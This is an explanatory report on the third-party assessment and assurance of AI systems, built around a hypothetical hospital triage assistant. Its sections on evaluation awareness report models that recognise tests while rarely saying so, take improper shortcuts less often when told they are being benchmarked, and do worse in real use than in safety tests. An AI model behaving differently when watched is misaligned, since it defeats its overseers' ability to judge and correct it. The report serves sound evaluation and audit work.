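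Companies in the ranking also receive many of the questions that people ask there, and can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this material in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. A model can improve in this way without having seen the test questions, because it can learn what kind of answer wins votes. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. That is a reason for caution about their criticism of the organisers, but it doesn't explain why identical copies of a model got different scores.

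The same selection would undermine the triage test. An assistant with a true miss rate of 2 percent has about a 4 percent chance of missing three or fewer of 400 emergencies. If the company tests ten equally poor versions, each on a different set of 400 emergencies, the chance that at least one passes is about 34 percent. If all ten are tested on the same set, the chance is lower but still above 4 percent. The assessor therefore needs to know how many versions the company tried, as well as how the published one performed.

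### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The models' AUC, the measure that researchers applied to Epic's sepsis model, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing. Within each family of commercial models, the newest did best. The choice of records may explain some of this, because those from real use contained a larger share of coding work.

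Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show how well models can recognise a test, but not how often they consider the question unprompted. A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to how often it does so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 percent and 11 percent. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore very weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one.

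Anthropic looked for internal signs of this recognition in its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses the figures in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. In 43 percent of transcripts from an automated audit, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32 and 36 percent. These percentages come from an audit, so they don't describe ordinary use. The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount the rest of the assessment.

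Evidence about the effect is mixed. Another LessWrong user (peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by an improper shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in 7 percent after the user added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and the user calls the work very tentative.

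By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than when making comparable decisions in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its performance. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

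The two results conflict less than they appear to. The line given to Fable 5.2 mentioned a benchmark but also said that it measured behaviour, which is close to stating the purpose. A model's guess about what the assessor wants may therefore affect its behaviour more than recognising that it is being tested. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models with the largest gaps were also the ones that most often stated a wrong purpose. An assessor can't correct for this by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than test behaviour, because it may be better.

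Sometimes an assessor should decline to reach a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. Refusing seems right when the question is whether a model would misbehave if it thought nobody was checking. Such recognition is a smaller problem for claims about ordinary competence, though still worth investigating.

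An assessor may never find out whether the triage assistant behaves differently in testing because it detects the test or because the cases are different. Fraile Navarro and colleagues got very different results from the same models when they rewrote exam-style cases in patients' own words, and the change in format alone could explain that.

### What queries alone can establish

Researchers have worked out mathematically what an auditor can learn by sending a system questions and reading its answers. Most of this work concerns demographic parity, which compares how often a system gives a favourable answer to each of two groups. If a hiring tool recommends 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the gap is 15 percentage points.

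If the company answers honestly, the auditor can estimate the gap from a random sample of applicants. With 200 men and 200 women, the estimate will usually be within about 10 points of the true gap, and more queries will narrow that range. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) studies how to choose queries so that the auditor needs fewer of them, which requires the auditor to know something about the kind of model under audit. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) summarises an earlier result that no strategy beats random sampling for very flexible models.

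Even if the company answers the 400 queries honestly, it could later replace the model with any other that gives the same answers. *Active Fairness Auditing* calls an estimate manipulation-proof if every such replacement would have nearly the same gap. A simple scoring formula limits how different a replacement can be, because a few answers can determine most of the others. But a very flexible model could give the 400 recorded answers and treat everyone else differently. *Fairness Auditing* calculates that more queries and a stricter tolerance reduce the company's freedom to change the model but don't remove it.

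If the company can change its answers during the audit, hiding a gap takes very few changes. Godinot and colleagues give the minimum:

changed answers = (true gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group

Suppose the audit tolerates a gap of 5 points. To hide the hiring tool's 15-point gap, the company has to change the tool's answers for 10 percent of the women in the audit. That means changing 20 answers if the audit includes 200 women, but only two if it includes 20. This is another reason to include enough people from small groups.

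An auditor can catch some changes by including cases whose ordinary answers it already knows, perhaps because it sent them earlier from a customer's account. If the company can't tell which cases these are, the chance of detection is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of answers changed)^(number of check cases)

If a company changes 20 of 400 answers, an auditor with 20 check cases has a 64 percent chance of catching at least one change, and an auditor with 59 has a 95 percent chance. If the company changes only two answers, 20 check cases give about a 10 percent chance. The auditor can also use prior knowledge of the right answers, an approach studied in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), but this protection weakens if the company knows what the auditor knows.

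Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real test inside a much larger one. The company has to commit to answers for, say, 4,000 applicants, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method to read 400 of them without revealing which. By the same formula, the company would need about 200 changes to hide the gap across the whole set if half the applicants are women. Godinot and colleagues prove that hiding the test makes manipulation harder and easier to detect, but the auditor needs a much larger number of realistic cases. The company could still serve a different model after the audit, so the auditor has to keep comparing the answers with those ordinary customers get.

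A company can exploit an auditor's queries without altering a model. Godinot and colleagues recount a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, which lets outsiders search advertisements on Meta's platforms. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scams it found. This removed some scams, but only where the regulators were looking, so their searches made the platforms look much cleaner than they were for users.

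### Making the test resemble use

The easiest precaution, suggested by the PIP case, is to record the exact version and settings and rerun part of the test after installation. If the assessor has the files, it can also record a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But a hash doesn't show that the hospital is running that file, and a company that rents its model may know it only by name. Cryptographic proofs can sometimes show that the running system matches the recorded file, but Godinot and colleagues note that these need the provider's cooperation and can require a lot of computing. Secure hardware is another option, though the assessor then has to trust its manufacturer.

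An assessor's private test cases stay unseen only until the assessor sends them to the company's computers, so each set is safe for one use. The company should also name the version it wants assessed beforehand, or it could submit several and pick the one that happened to score best. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once. A hospital could put similar terms in its contract. New cases won't stop a system from recognizing that it is being tested if they still read like an exam.

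Test cases taken from real use are harder for a model to recognise as tests. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes an OpenAI method in which a new model continues real conversations people had with an earlier model. On measures of test awareness, these replies came much closer to live use than ordinary tests did. In a study of GPT-5.4, the method predicted correctly 92 percent of the time whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, counting only kinds whose rate changed by at least half. A baseline built from difficult prompts was right 54 percent of the time, according to the study's LessWrong summary.

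Replaying conversations works less well for agents, because someone has to simulate the files, tools and websites the agents would have used. OpenAI also says in *Deployment Simulation* that the method covers only risks above a certain frequency in current use, so the replayed conversations would rarely include an aortic dissection. Outside assessors usually can't see private conversations, although OpenAI found that a public collection of chats could serve as a partial substitute. If the triage company's assistant asks questions, the new version might ask different ones from those the recorded patients answered.

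The most direct check is to compare test results with results in live use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Suppose the assistant misses 6 of 400 emergencies in the test and 20 of 360 in its first three months at the hospital. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the patients may have been harder to assess, or the company may have changed the software. The hospital should rule these out before concluding that the model recognised the test. The comparison can also miss a real gap, because some patients whose emergencies were missed go home and are never counted. It also comes too late for the first patients, unless the hospital runs a silent trial before anyone relies on the ratings.

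### Systems for which this matters little

An assessor can mostly set these worries aside when it has its own copy of a fixed classifier. For example, a hospital might use a small program that calculates a patient's risk from ten numbers, including age, pulse and blood pressure. The assessor runs the program file on its own computer with new patients' data, and later confirms that the hospital installed the same file. The company can't change the answers during the test or substitute another model without changing the file.

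Having access to the system isn't enough by itself. Emissions testers had Volkswagen's cars in their laboratory, but the cars could detect test conditions. The classifier receives the same ten numerical inputs in a test as in use, so it can't detect a test if the data come from ordinary patients. The company could still have picked the version that did best on its own data out of many, but testing on the assessor's new patients would correct for that.

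The triage assistant has none of these protections by default. It runs on a rented model that the supplier can change, it reads free text that may reveal that it is being tested, and the company can see the assessor's queries. The hospital could reduce the risk by choosing a product built on an open model and having the assessor run a saved copy. The test would still need to use real patients' messages, because a saved copy can detect an artificial test message as easily as the original can.

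## Writing the assessor's conclusion

The triage assistant's assessor may finish with a trial result, a dozen traced complaints and some open questions about which version of the model is running. The hospital needs a judgement it can act on. Accountants have long had to form judgements from mixed evidence like this, and they use standard wording to show readers how much work supports a conclusion.

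### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 (Revised) is the main international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions or security controls. It defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assessor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything suggested that the claim was wrong.

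Suppose the triage company states that it reviewed every report of a missed emergency within five working days. The two conclusions might read:

- **Reasonable assurance:** "In our opinion, the company's statement is correct in all material respects."
- **Limited assurance:** "Based on our procedures and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the company's statement is materially wrong."

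"Material" means large enough to affect a reader's decision, so one review that took six days probably wouldn't be material. Readers can easily mistake the limited-assurance wording for a finding that nothing is wrong. An assessor who read 100 reports and one who read ten could both use that wording truthfully. The standard therefore requires the assessor to summarize the work and warn that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. It also requires enough work to give readers meaningfully more confidence than they had before.

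Neither level of assurance corresponds to a percentage. A 95 percent confidence bound accounts only for chance, while the assessor's level of assurance also depends on whether the labels were right, the logs were complete and the company tested the right version. A report could contain a correctly calculated 95 percent bound and still offer only limited assurance.

An assessor who can't accept a claim as it stands has three other options. A qualified conclusion accepts the claim except for a stated part, an adverse conclusion rejects it, and a disclaimer declines to reach a conclusion for lack of evidence. The choice depends on the exact claim. In the first triage trial, the assistant missed none of 80 emergencies, which left an upper bound of 3.7 percent on its miss rate. The assessor should reject a company's statement that this trial established a miss rate of at most 2 percent with 95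 percent confidence, because it is false. If the company states only that the assistant misses at most 2 percent of emergencies, the assessor should disclaim, because that may well be true but the trial doesn't establish it.

### Certificates, opinions and reports of findings

A hospital can ask an assessor for a certificate, an opinion or a report of findings without an opinion. Accountants call the last an agreed-upon procedures report, because the client and accountant agree beforehand exactly what the accountant will do.

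| Product | What the reader gets | What the reader doesn't get | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Confirmation that the subject met the requirements, for a stated scope and period | How narrowly it passed, or what worried the assessor | Many buyers need the same quick answer |
| Opinion | A judgement, with its criteria, level of assurance and a summary of the work | Most of the underlying evidence | The reader can't easily judge the evidence |
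| Report of findings | What the assessor did and found | A view on whether the results are good enough | The reader has the expertise and criteria to decide |

A report of findings might state that the assessor reran 50 saved cases on the hospital's installation and that 49 got the same rating as before. The hospital has to decide whether the one difference matters. It also has to ask who chose the procedures, because a company that orders only checks that favor its system will get a favorable report, even from an honest assessor.

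For the triage assistant, the hospital would probably want an opinion on missed emergencies and a report of findings on the installed version. A certificate could cover the company's management system.

### An assurance case for the triage assistant

An assurance case sets out in full the chain of reasoning behind an opinion. The assessor starts with a top claim, breaks it into smaller claims, ties each to evidence and records any doubts. The safety case that Waymo uses before releasing software is an assurance case about safety.

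Suppose the top claim is that the assistant is fit to suggest how urgently adults at these hospitals need care, with a nurse reading every suggestion. A small case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant misses at most 2 percent of emergencies | It missed none of 80 at four hospitals | The true rate could be 3.7 percent, or about 7 percent if results cluster by hospital | Not established |
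| 2. It gives the top rating to at most 20 percent of other patients | It did so for 192 of 1,920 | With the same clustering, the true rate could be about 18 percent | Supported |
| 3. The panel identified the emergencies correctly | Three physicians labelled every patient independently | They disagreed about 6 of the 80 | Supported |
| 4. The hospitals run the version tested | The settings match, and 49 of 50 saved cases got the same rating | The model's supplier could change it without notice | Supported on the day of the check |
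| 5. The company investigates missed emergencies properly | An auditor traced 12 past reports and found no problems | The company could still have mishandled about a fifth of its reports | Weakly supported |
| 6. Nurses correct the assistant's errors without adding as many of their own | None, because the nurses couldn't see the ratings | Nurses may trust a wrong rating | Untested |

The first branch fails because the trial was too small. The sixth has no evidence, which a reader could easily overlook in a report organised around the tests the company happened to run. The branches also depend on each other. If the panel's labels were unreliable, the first two claims would lose their support as well.

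The company could repair the first branch with a larger trial at more hospitals. Or the assessor could weaken the top claim and state only that the assistant is fit for a supervised pilot in which a nurse rates each patient before seeing its suggestion. The weaker claim doesn't require a proven miss rate of 2 percent, and the pilot would provide evidence for the sixth branch.

Even if every claim had good support, small doubts would add up. An assessor who is 95 percent sure of each of six claims can be only about 74 percent sure that all six are true, if the doubts are independent. However the doubts are related, the figure can't fall below 70 percent.

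An assurance case can also become a defence of a decision someone has already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They had left about 40 percent of the hazards open, and the contractor, BAE Systems, didn't make this clear when it handed over the work. The assessor should list every unresolved doubt beside the conclusion, where the person making the decision will see it, and say what evidence would settle it.

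### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a much larger argument of this kind. One part concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The argument for "low" has eight main claims about what the models could do covertly, how likely they are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent the harm.

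One of the eight is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It says two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Several lines of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them if they are independent. They justify much less if the same problem could undermine them all, and Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

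In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm had probably been low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

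The assessor's reason for agreeing affects how long the conclusion will hold. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, the conclusion becomes less reassuring with each more capable model. Good safeguards might also have protected against harm from the next model.

The review also shows that a claim can probably be true even if the evidence offered doesn't establish it. Suppose a hospital believes, before any test, that 90 percent of triage assistants like this one are good enough. The company's test passes 90 percent of good assistants but also 80 percent of bad ones. The chance that an assistant is good after passing is:

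(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 91 percent

The assistant is probably good, but the hospital already thought so, and the pass raised that probability by just one percentage point. If the test passed only 5 percent of bad assistants, a pass would raise the probability to above 99 percent. METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk also concerns how often a bad system would pass.

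METR had earlier judged a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions weren't detailed enough, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this".

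A third review shows that a system can be low-risk and still fail a criterion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor who reported only the level of risk would have omitted that the models may have crossed this threshold.

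The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR staff got employee-like access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. An unused veto still matters because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed a more critical review to appear. Here, the published criticism is severe enough to suggest that Anthropic wasn't suppressing much.

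### Grading process and outcome separately

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University try to standardise how an assessor gets from evidence to a grade. Under their prototype, the assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades the team's process and the resulting outcome separately at each stage of the system's life, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring it in service. The possible grades are lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading.

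Suppose the triage company spent months learning how nurses work and got every hospital to approve the new procedure, but the assistant adds a step that nurses skip on busy nights. The process would deserve a high grade and the outcome a low one. A single combined grade would look average, and the hospital wouldn't know whether to distrust the company or the product.

The assessor finally gives the whole system one of four grades. The top three mean that the system follows the best current practice, meets only baseline expectations, or falls short of them. The lowest means that the assessor didn't get enough access to judge. It is similar to a disclaimer, but because it ranks lowest, a company can't improve its grade by withholding records.

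The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already stopped using it. They interviewed four employees there and used the interviews to develop the grading scheme and improve the interview questions. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing it. They interviewed seven people there, three of whom used the tool. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

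The researchers found early evidence that the method works in different organisations and can identify problems specific to each system, though assessors need some flexibility and have to choose the right time to use it. But members of the research team applied their own method, so the pilots can't show whether an outside assessor would give the same grades. They recruited the experts starting from their own professional contacts, and those experts judged a method they hadn't used. Neither pilot included an interview with someone from an affected community, such as a person applying for housing, although the method calls for one. The researchers call the evidence exploratory and say that a real test of effectiveness would need a randomised study over several years.

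The scheme also gives every subcategory equal weight, which makes it easier to use across industries. But a hospital should care far more about missed heart attacks than about untidy documentation, so the individual grades are more useful to it than the overall one.

### What readers take from a report

A careful conclusion can still mislead people who read only part of it, as HireVue's press release showed. EY advises policymakers to address the expectations gap around AI assessments, but assessors can do much of this themselves through how they word their conclusions.

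People often misunderstand words for probability. In the 1950s Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report they had all approved. Their answers ranged from a 20 to an 80 percent chance. A hospital manager and an assessor could disagree just as widely about a "low" risk of missed emergencies, so the assessor should give a number wherever the evidence supports one. Where it doesn't, the assessor can at least say what decision the word is meant to support.

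The order of information also matters. Jurkovic and colleagues put the scope of their review and Anthropic's right to veto it above their findings, where readers would see them first. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also think companies should have a chance to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions.

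Most people will see only a sentence or two of the conclusion, so the assessor should write a short version that includes the main limitation. For example, the section heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes both METR's conclusion and its doubts about the methodology. The hospital's contract could require the company to quote the short version in full or not at all.

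The assessor can also show a draft to a few nurses and ask what they would do differently at work after reading it. If one of them would stop checking patients the assistant rates as non-urgent, the draft needs rewriting, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

### Two conclusions about the triage assistant

Both of these specimen conclusions describe the same evidence. The first is overstated:

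> In our opinion, the triage assistant is safe and reliable for use in emergency departments. In an independent trial with 2,000 patients, it missed no emergencies. This confirms, with 95 percent confidence, that it misses no more than 2 percent of emergencies. The company has mature procedures for investigating errors, and hospitals can rely on the assistant to support their nurses.

The figures support the second:

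> The hospitals chose and paid us. We tested the version of the assistant recorded in the annex on 2,000 adults who typed their symptoms in English at four hospitals. A panel of physicians identified 80 emergencies, and the assistant gave all 80 the top rating. At 95 percent confidence, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3.7 percent, or about 7 percent if results cluster by hospital as strongly as we assumed. The trial therefore does not establish the company's claim that the miss rate is at most 2 percent, and we give no opinion on whether that claim is true. The assistant also gave the top rating to 192 of the 1,920 other patients, which is within the hospitals' limit. We found no problems in the handling of 12 past error reports, but 12 is too few to rule out occasional mishandling. We did not test how nurses respond to the ratings. In our opinion, the evidence supports a supervised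 pilot in which a nurse rates every patient before seeing the assistant's rating, but it does not support using the assistant to decide which patients can safely wait.

In the first conclusion, only the statement of 95 percent confidence is plainly false. The other sentences mislead by being vague or leaving something out.

| Overstated wording | Supported wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "safe and reliable" | "supports a supervised pilot" | The conclusion names a use that the evidence can justify |
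| "emergency departments" | "adults who typed their symptoms in English at four hospitals" | Readers can see whether their own patients are covered |
| "an independent trial" | "The hospitals chose and paid us" | Readers can judge the assessor's independence for themselves |
| "2,000 patients" | "80 emergencies" | The number is the one that determines the bound on missed emergencies |
| "confirms, with 95 percent confidence" | "could still be as high as 3.7 percent, or about 7 percent" | The doubt appears as a figure, together with the assumption behind it |
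| "mature procedures" | "no problems in 12 past error reports" | The conclusion gives the evidence instead of a compliment |
| "rely on the assistant to support their nurses" | "We did not test how nurses respond" | An untested claim becomes a stated gap |

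## Reassessing a system as it changes

The evidence supports the conclusion about the triage assistant only for one recorded version, the adults at four hospitals and the limits those hospitals chose. If any of these changes, the conclusion may no longer hold, even if the assessor made no mistakes and nobody at the hospitals notices the change.

### What can change

The company rents its language model, so the supplier can update it. An update that improves the model on average can still make it worse at recognising strokes. The company can also change the assistant's instructions or tools. Adding "avoid alarming patients" to the instructions might lead the assistant to classify some emergencies as routine.

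The assistant's performance can also change while its software stays the same, which engineers call drift. A new virus may bring in patients with unfamiliar symptoms, or regular visitors may learn that typing "chest pain" gets them seen sooner. Nurses who have seen no serious error for months may stop checking the ratings.

| What changes | How it may show | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | The supplier announces a new version, or saved cases get different ratings | Missed emergencies and false alarms, for all kinds of patient |
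| The assistant's instructions or tools | The company's change log, or different ratings for saved cases | Cases that use the changed part, and a sample of the rest |
| The patients | A shift in their ages, languages or symptoms, or in the share who get the top rating | Accuracy on current patients at that hospital |
| The nurses' habits | Nurses overrule fewer ratings or stop opening the screen | The nurses and the assistant together |
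| The rules | A new law, standard or hospital limit | The old evidence against the new criteria, with new tests only where it falls short |

Rerunning saved cases is an easy way to detect a change in the software, but it can't detect a change in the patient population because the saved cases stay the same.

The rules can change while everything else stays the same. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that most standards for high-risk systems were still unfinished in October 2026. When a standard on accuracy appears, the triage company will have to check its own approach against it. The company may not need data from new patients. If the standard requires results by age group, the company can calculate them from the old data, provided it kept that data.

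### How much to test again

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies and insures AI agents. Its *Response to Consultation*, written in July 2026 for an international body that monitors the financial system, lists many changes that should prompt a reassessment, including new models, instructions, tools, permissions, users and hosting arrangements, as well as incidents and falling performance. AIUC generally prefers to retest only the affected parts if the organisation can demonstrate that the change does not affect the rest.

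That is easy to show for a change in where the company stores its logs. It is much harder for a change to the instructions, because the language model processes them with every message and one new line could affect any answer.

Comparing the old and new versions directly can save a lot of labelling. Suppose the company runs both on 10,000 stored patient messages, of which about 400 describe true emergencies, and the versions give different ratings to 150. Physicians need to label only those 150, because the versions did equally well on the messages they rated the same. The physicians find 12 emergencies to which only one version gave the top rating. The old version was right about ten of them and the new version about two, so the new version misses eight more of the 400 emergencies, a rise of about two percentage points. If the versions were equally good, a result this favourable to the old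 one would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

To compare the new version with the old one, the company must keep the old one running. A supplier that retires a model without much notice can make this comparison impossible, so the hospital should ask for a period in its contract when both versions are available.

### When the rules require a new assessment

Regulators and certifiers have different ways of deciding when someone has to look again.

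| Rules | What makes a new check due | Who decides that it is due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | The provider, or a notified body if one certified the system |
| US change control plans for medical devices | A significant change outside the authorised plan | The manufacturer at first, subject to the regulator |
| US guidance on bank models | A change, a drop in performance or another reason that matters for that model | The bank |
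| The AICPA and AIUC offering | Three months since the last test | The calendar |

### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

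Selling the assistant to children's hospitals would change its intended purpose, so the company would clearly need a new assessment. Replacing the language model is a harder case, because the company can't know whether the new model affects accuracy until it has tested it. It therefore has to do much of a reassessment to find out whether the law requires one. Under internal control, the company also decides for itself whether one is required. AIUC proposes a wider definition for financial firms, in which a change is material if it is "reasonably capable" of altering the risk or an earlier conclusion. That seems better, because the company would have to investigate before it knew whether the change had altered either.

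A hospital can trigger these rules too, because under Article 25 anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A hospital should therefore get advice before it rewrites the assistant's instructions. The exemption for systems already on the market ends when the design changes significantly, which gives a company a reason to leave an old version in place when a better one is available.

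Once a system is sold, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) studied this duty in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, when it was still a proposal. They wanted lawmakers to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria and to strengthen the safeguards around companies' internal checks. Their first point still applies to the final Act, which doesn't specify how many patients a provider must trace or how large a rise in errors its monitoring must be able to detect.

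### Updates approved in advance

In the US, a medical device manufacturer can get the FDA's permission for a range of updates before making them by including a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan should contain the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). With an authorised plan, the manufacturer can avoid a new submission for each significant change (McDermott Will & Emery, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*). The recommendations in the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), aren't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its own authorised plan will generally need a new submission.

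A plan for the triage assistant might let the company adopt a newer version of the same language model if the updated assistant misses at most 3 of 386 new emergencies and gives the top rating to no more than 20 percent of other patients. If it fails either test, the company keeps the old version. The plan would not cover extending the assistant to children.

This approach is faster than a new review and makes the company set its pass mark before it sees the results. But the FDA reviews the plan rather than the results of each update, so the plan's wording matters a great deal. If the plan let each version's miss rate exceed the previous version's by up to half a percentage point, four permitted updates could raise the rate from 2 to 4 percent. The plan should hold every version to the limit set for the original version. The approach also works only for changes that the company decides to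 make, so the company needs a supplier that won't replace the model without telling it.

### Bank models after the 2026 revision

US banks use statistical models to predict, for example, which borrowers will default. Under guidance from 2011, banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that three federal agencies had replaced that guidance in April 2026. The annual review is therefore no longer current US guidance.

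The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no fixed interval for validating models. The timing depends on the model's purpose and method, the frequency and scope of changes, and practical limits such as scarce data. MathWorks, which sells modelling software, points out that a bank can now revalidate a stable model when it changes or starts to perform badly, instead of every year.

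A yearly review of an unchanged model that predicts well may be a poor use of experts' time. But a bank that relies on triggers to prompt reviews needs monitoring good enough to detect them. If the monitoring is weak, the model may only get checked because an annual review is due. A sensible compromise is to review the model after every important change and set a maximum time between reviews.

Two other parts of the guidance would suit a hospital. Banks should monitor the models they buy and compare the predictions with what happened, even if the vendor won't disclose its code. A bank that urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A hospital might be in that position if the supplier withdrew the assistant's language model overnight.

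However, the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not its chatbot, although the chatbot probably changes more often. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools, and one of the agencies, the OCC, promises a request for information about banks' use of AI in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, so supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it.

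### Quarterly retesting by AICPA and AIUC

In October 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint offering that retests AI agents every quarter. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering combines certification under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls over areas such as security.

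AIUC-1 requires outside tests at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's purpose, invented statements and unauthorised actions. It also requires tests for risks that the customer defines, and the hospital would need to make sure those risks include missed emergencies. The standard is general enough to list healthcare advice as an example of an answer outside an agent's purpose.

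A fixed schedule prevents a company from postponing a test by calling a change minor. But if the supplier updates the model the day after a test, the updated assistant could treat patients for nearly three months before the next test. The schedule therefore works best alongside the retesting after changes that AIUC recommends.

The criteria can also change between tests. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). A buyer comparing two SOC 2 reports should check that the accountants used the same edition of the criteria.

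AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors who check a customer's controls, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance. An insurer that pays when an agent fails has good reason to find the agent's faults, but a business that sells certificates also has a reason to keep its customers. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance. Desai calls the joint offering a promising step, though her firm, Schellman, collects audit evidence for AIUC-1 certification.

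### How long it takes to notice a rise

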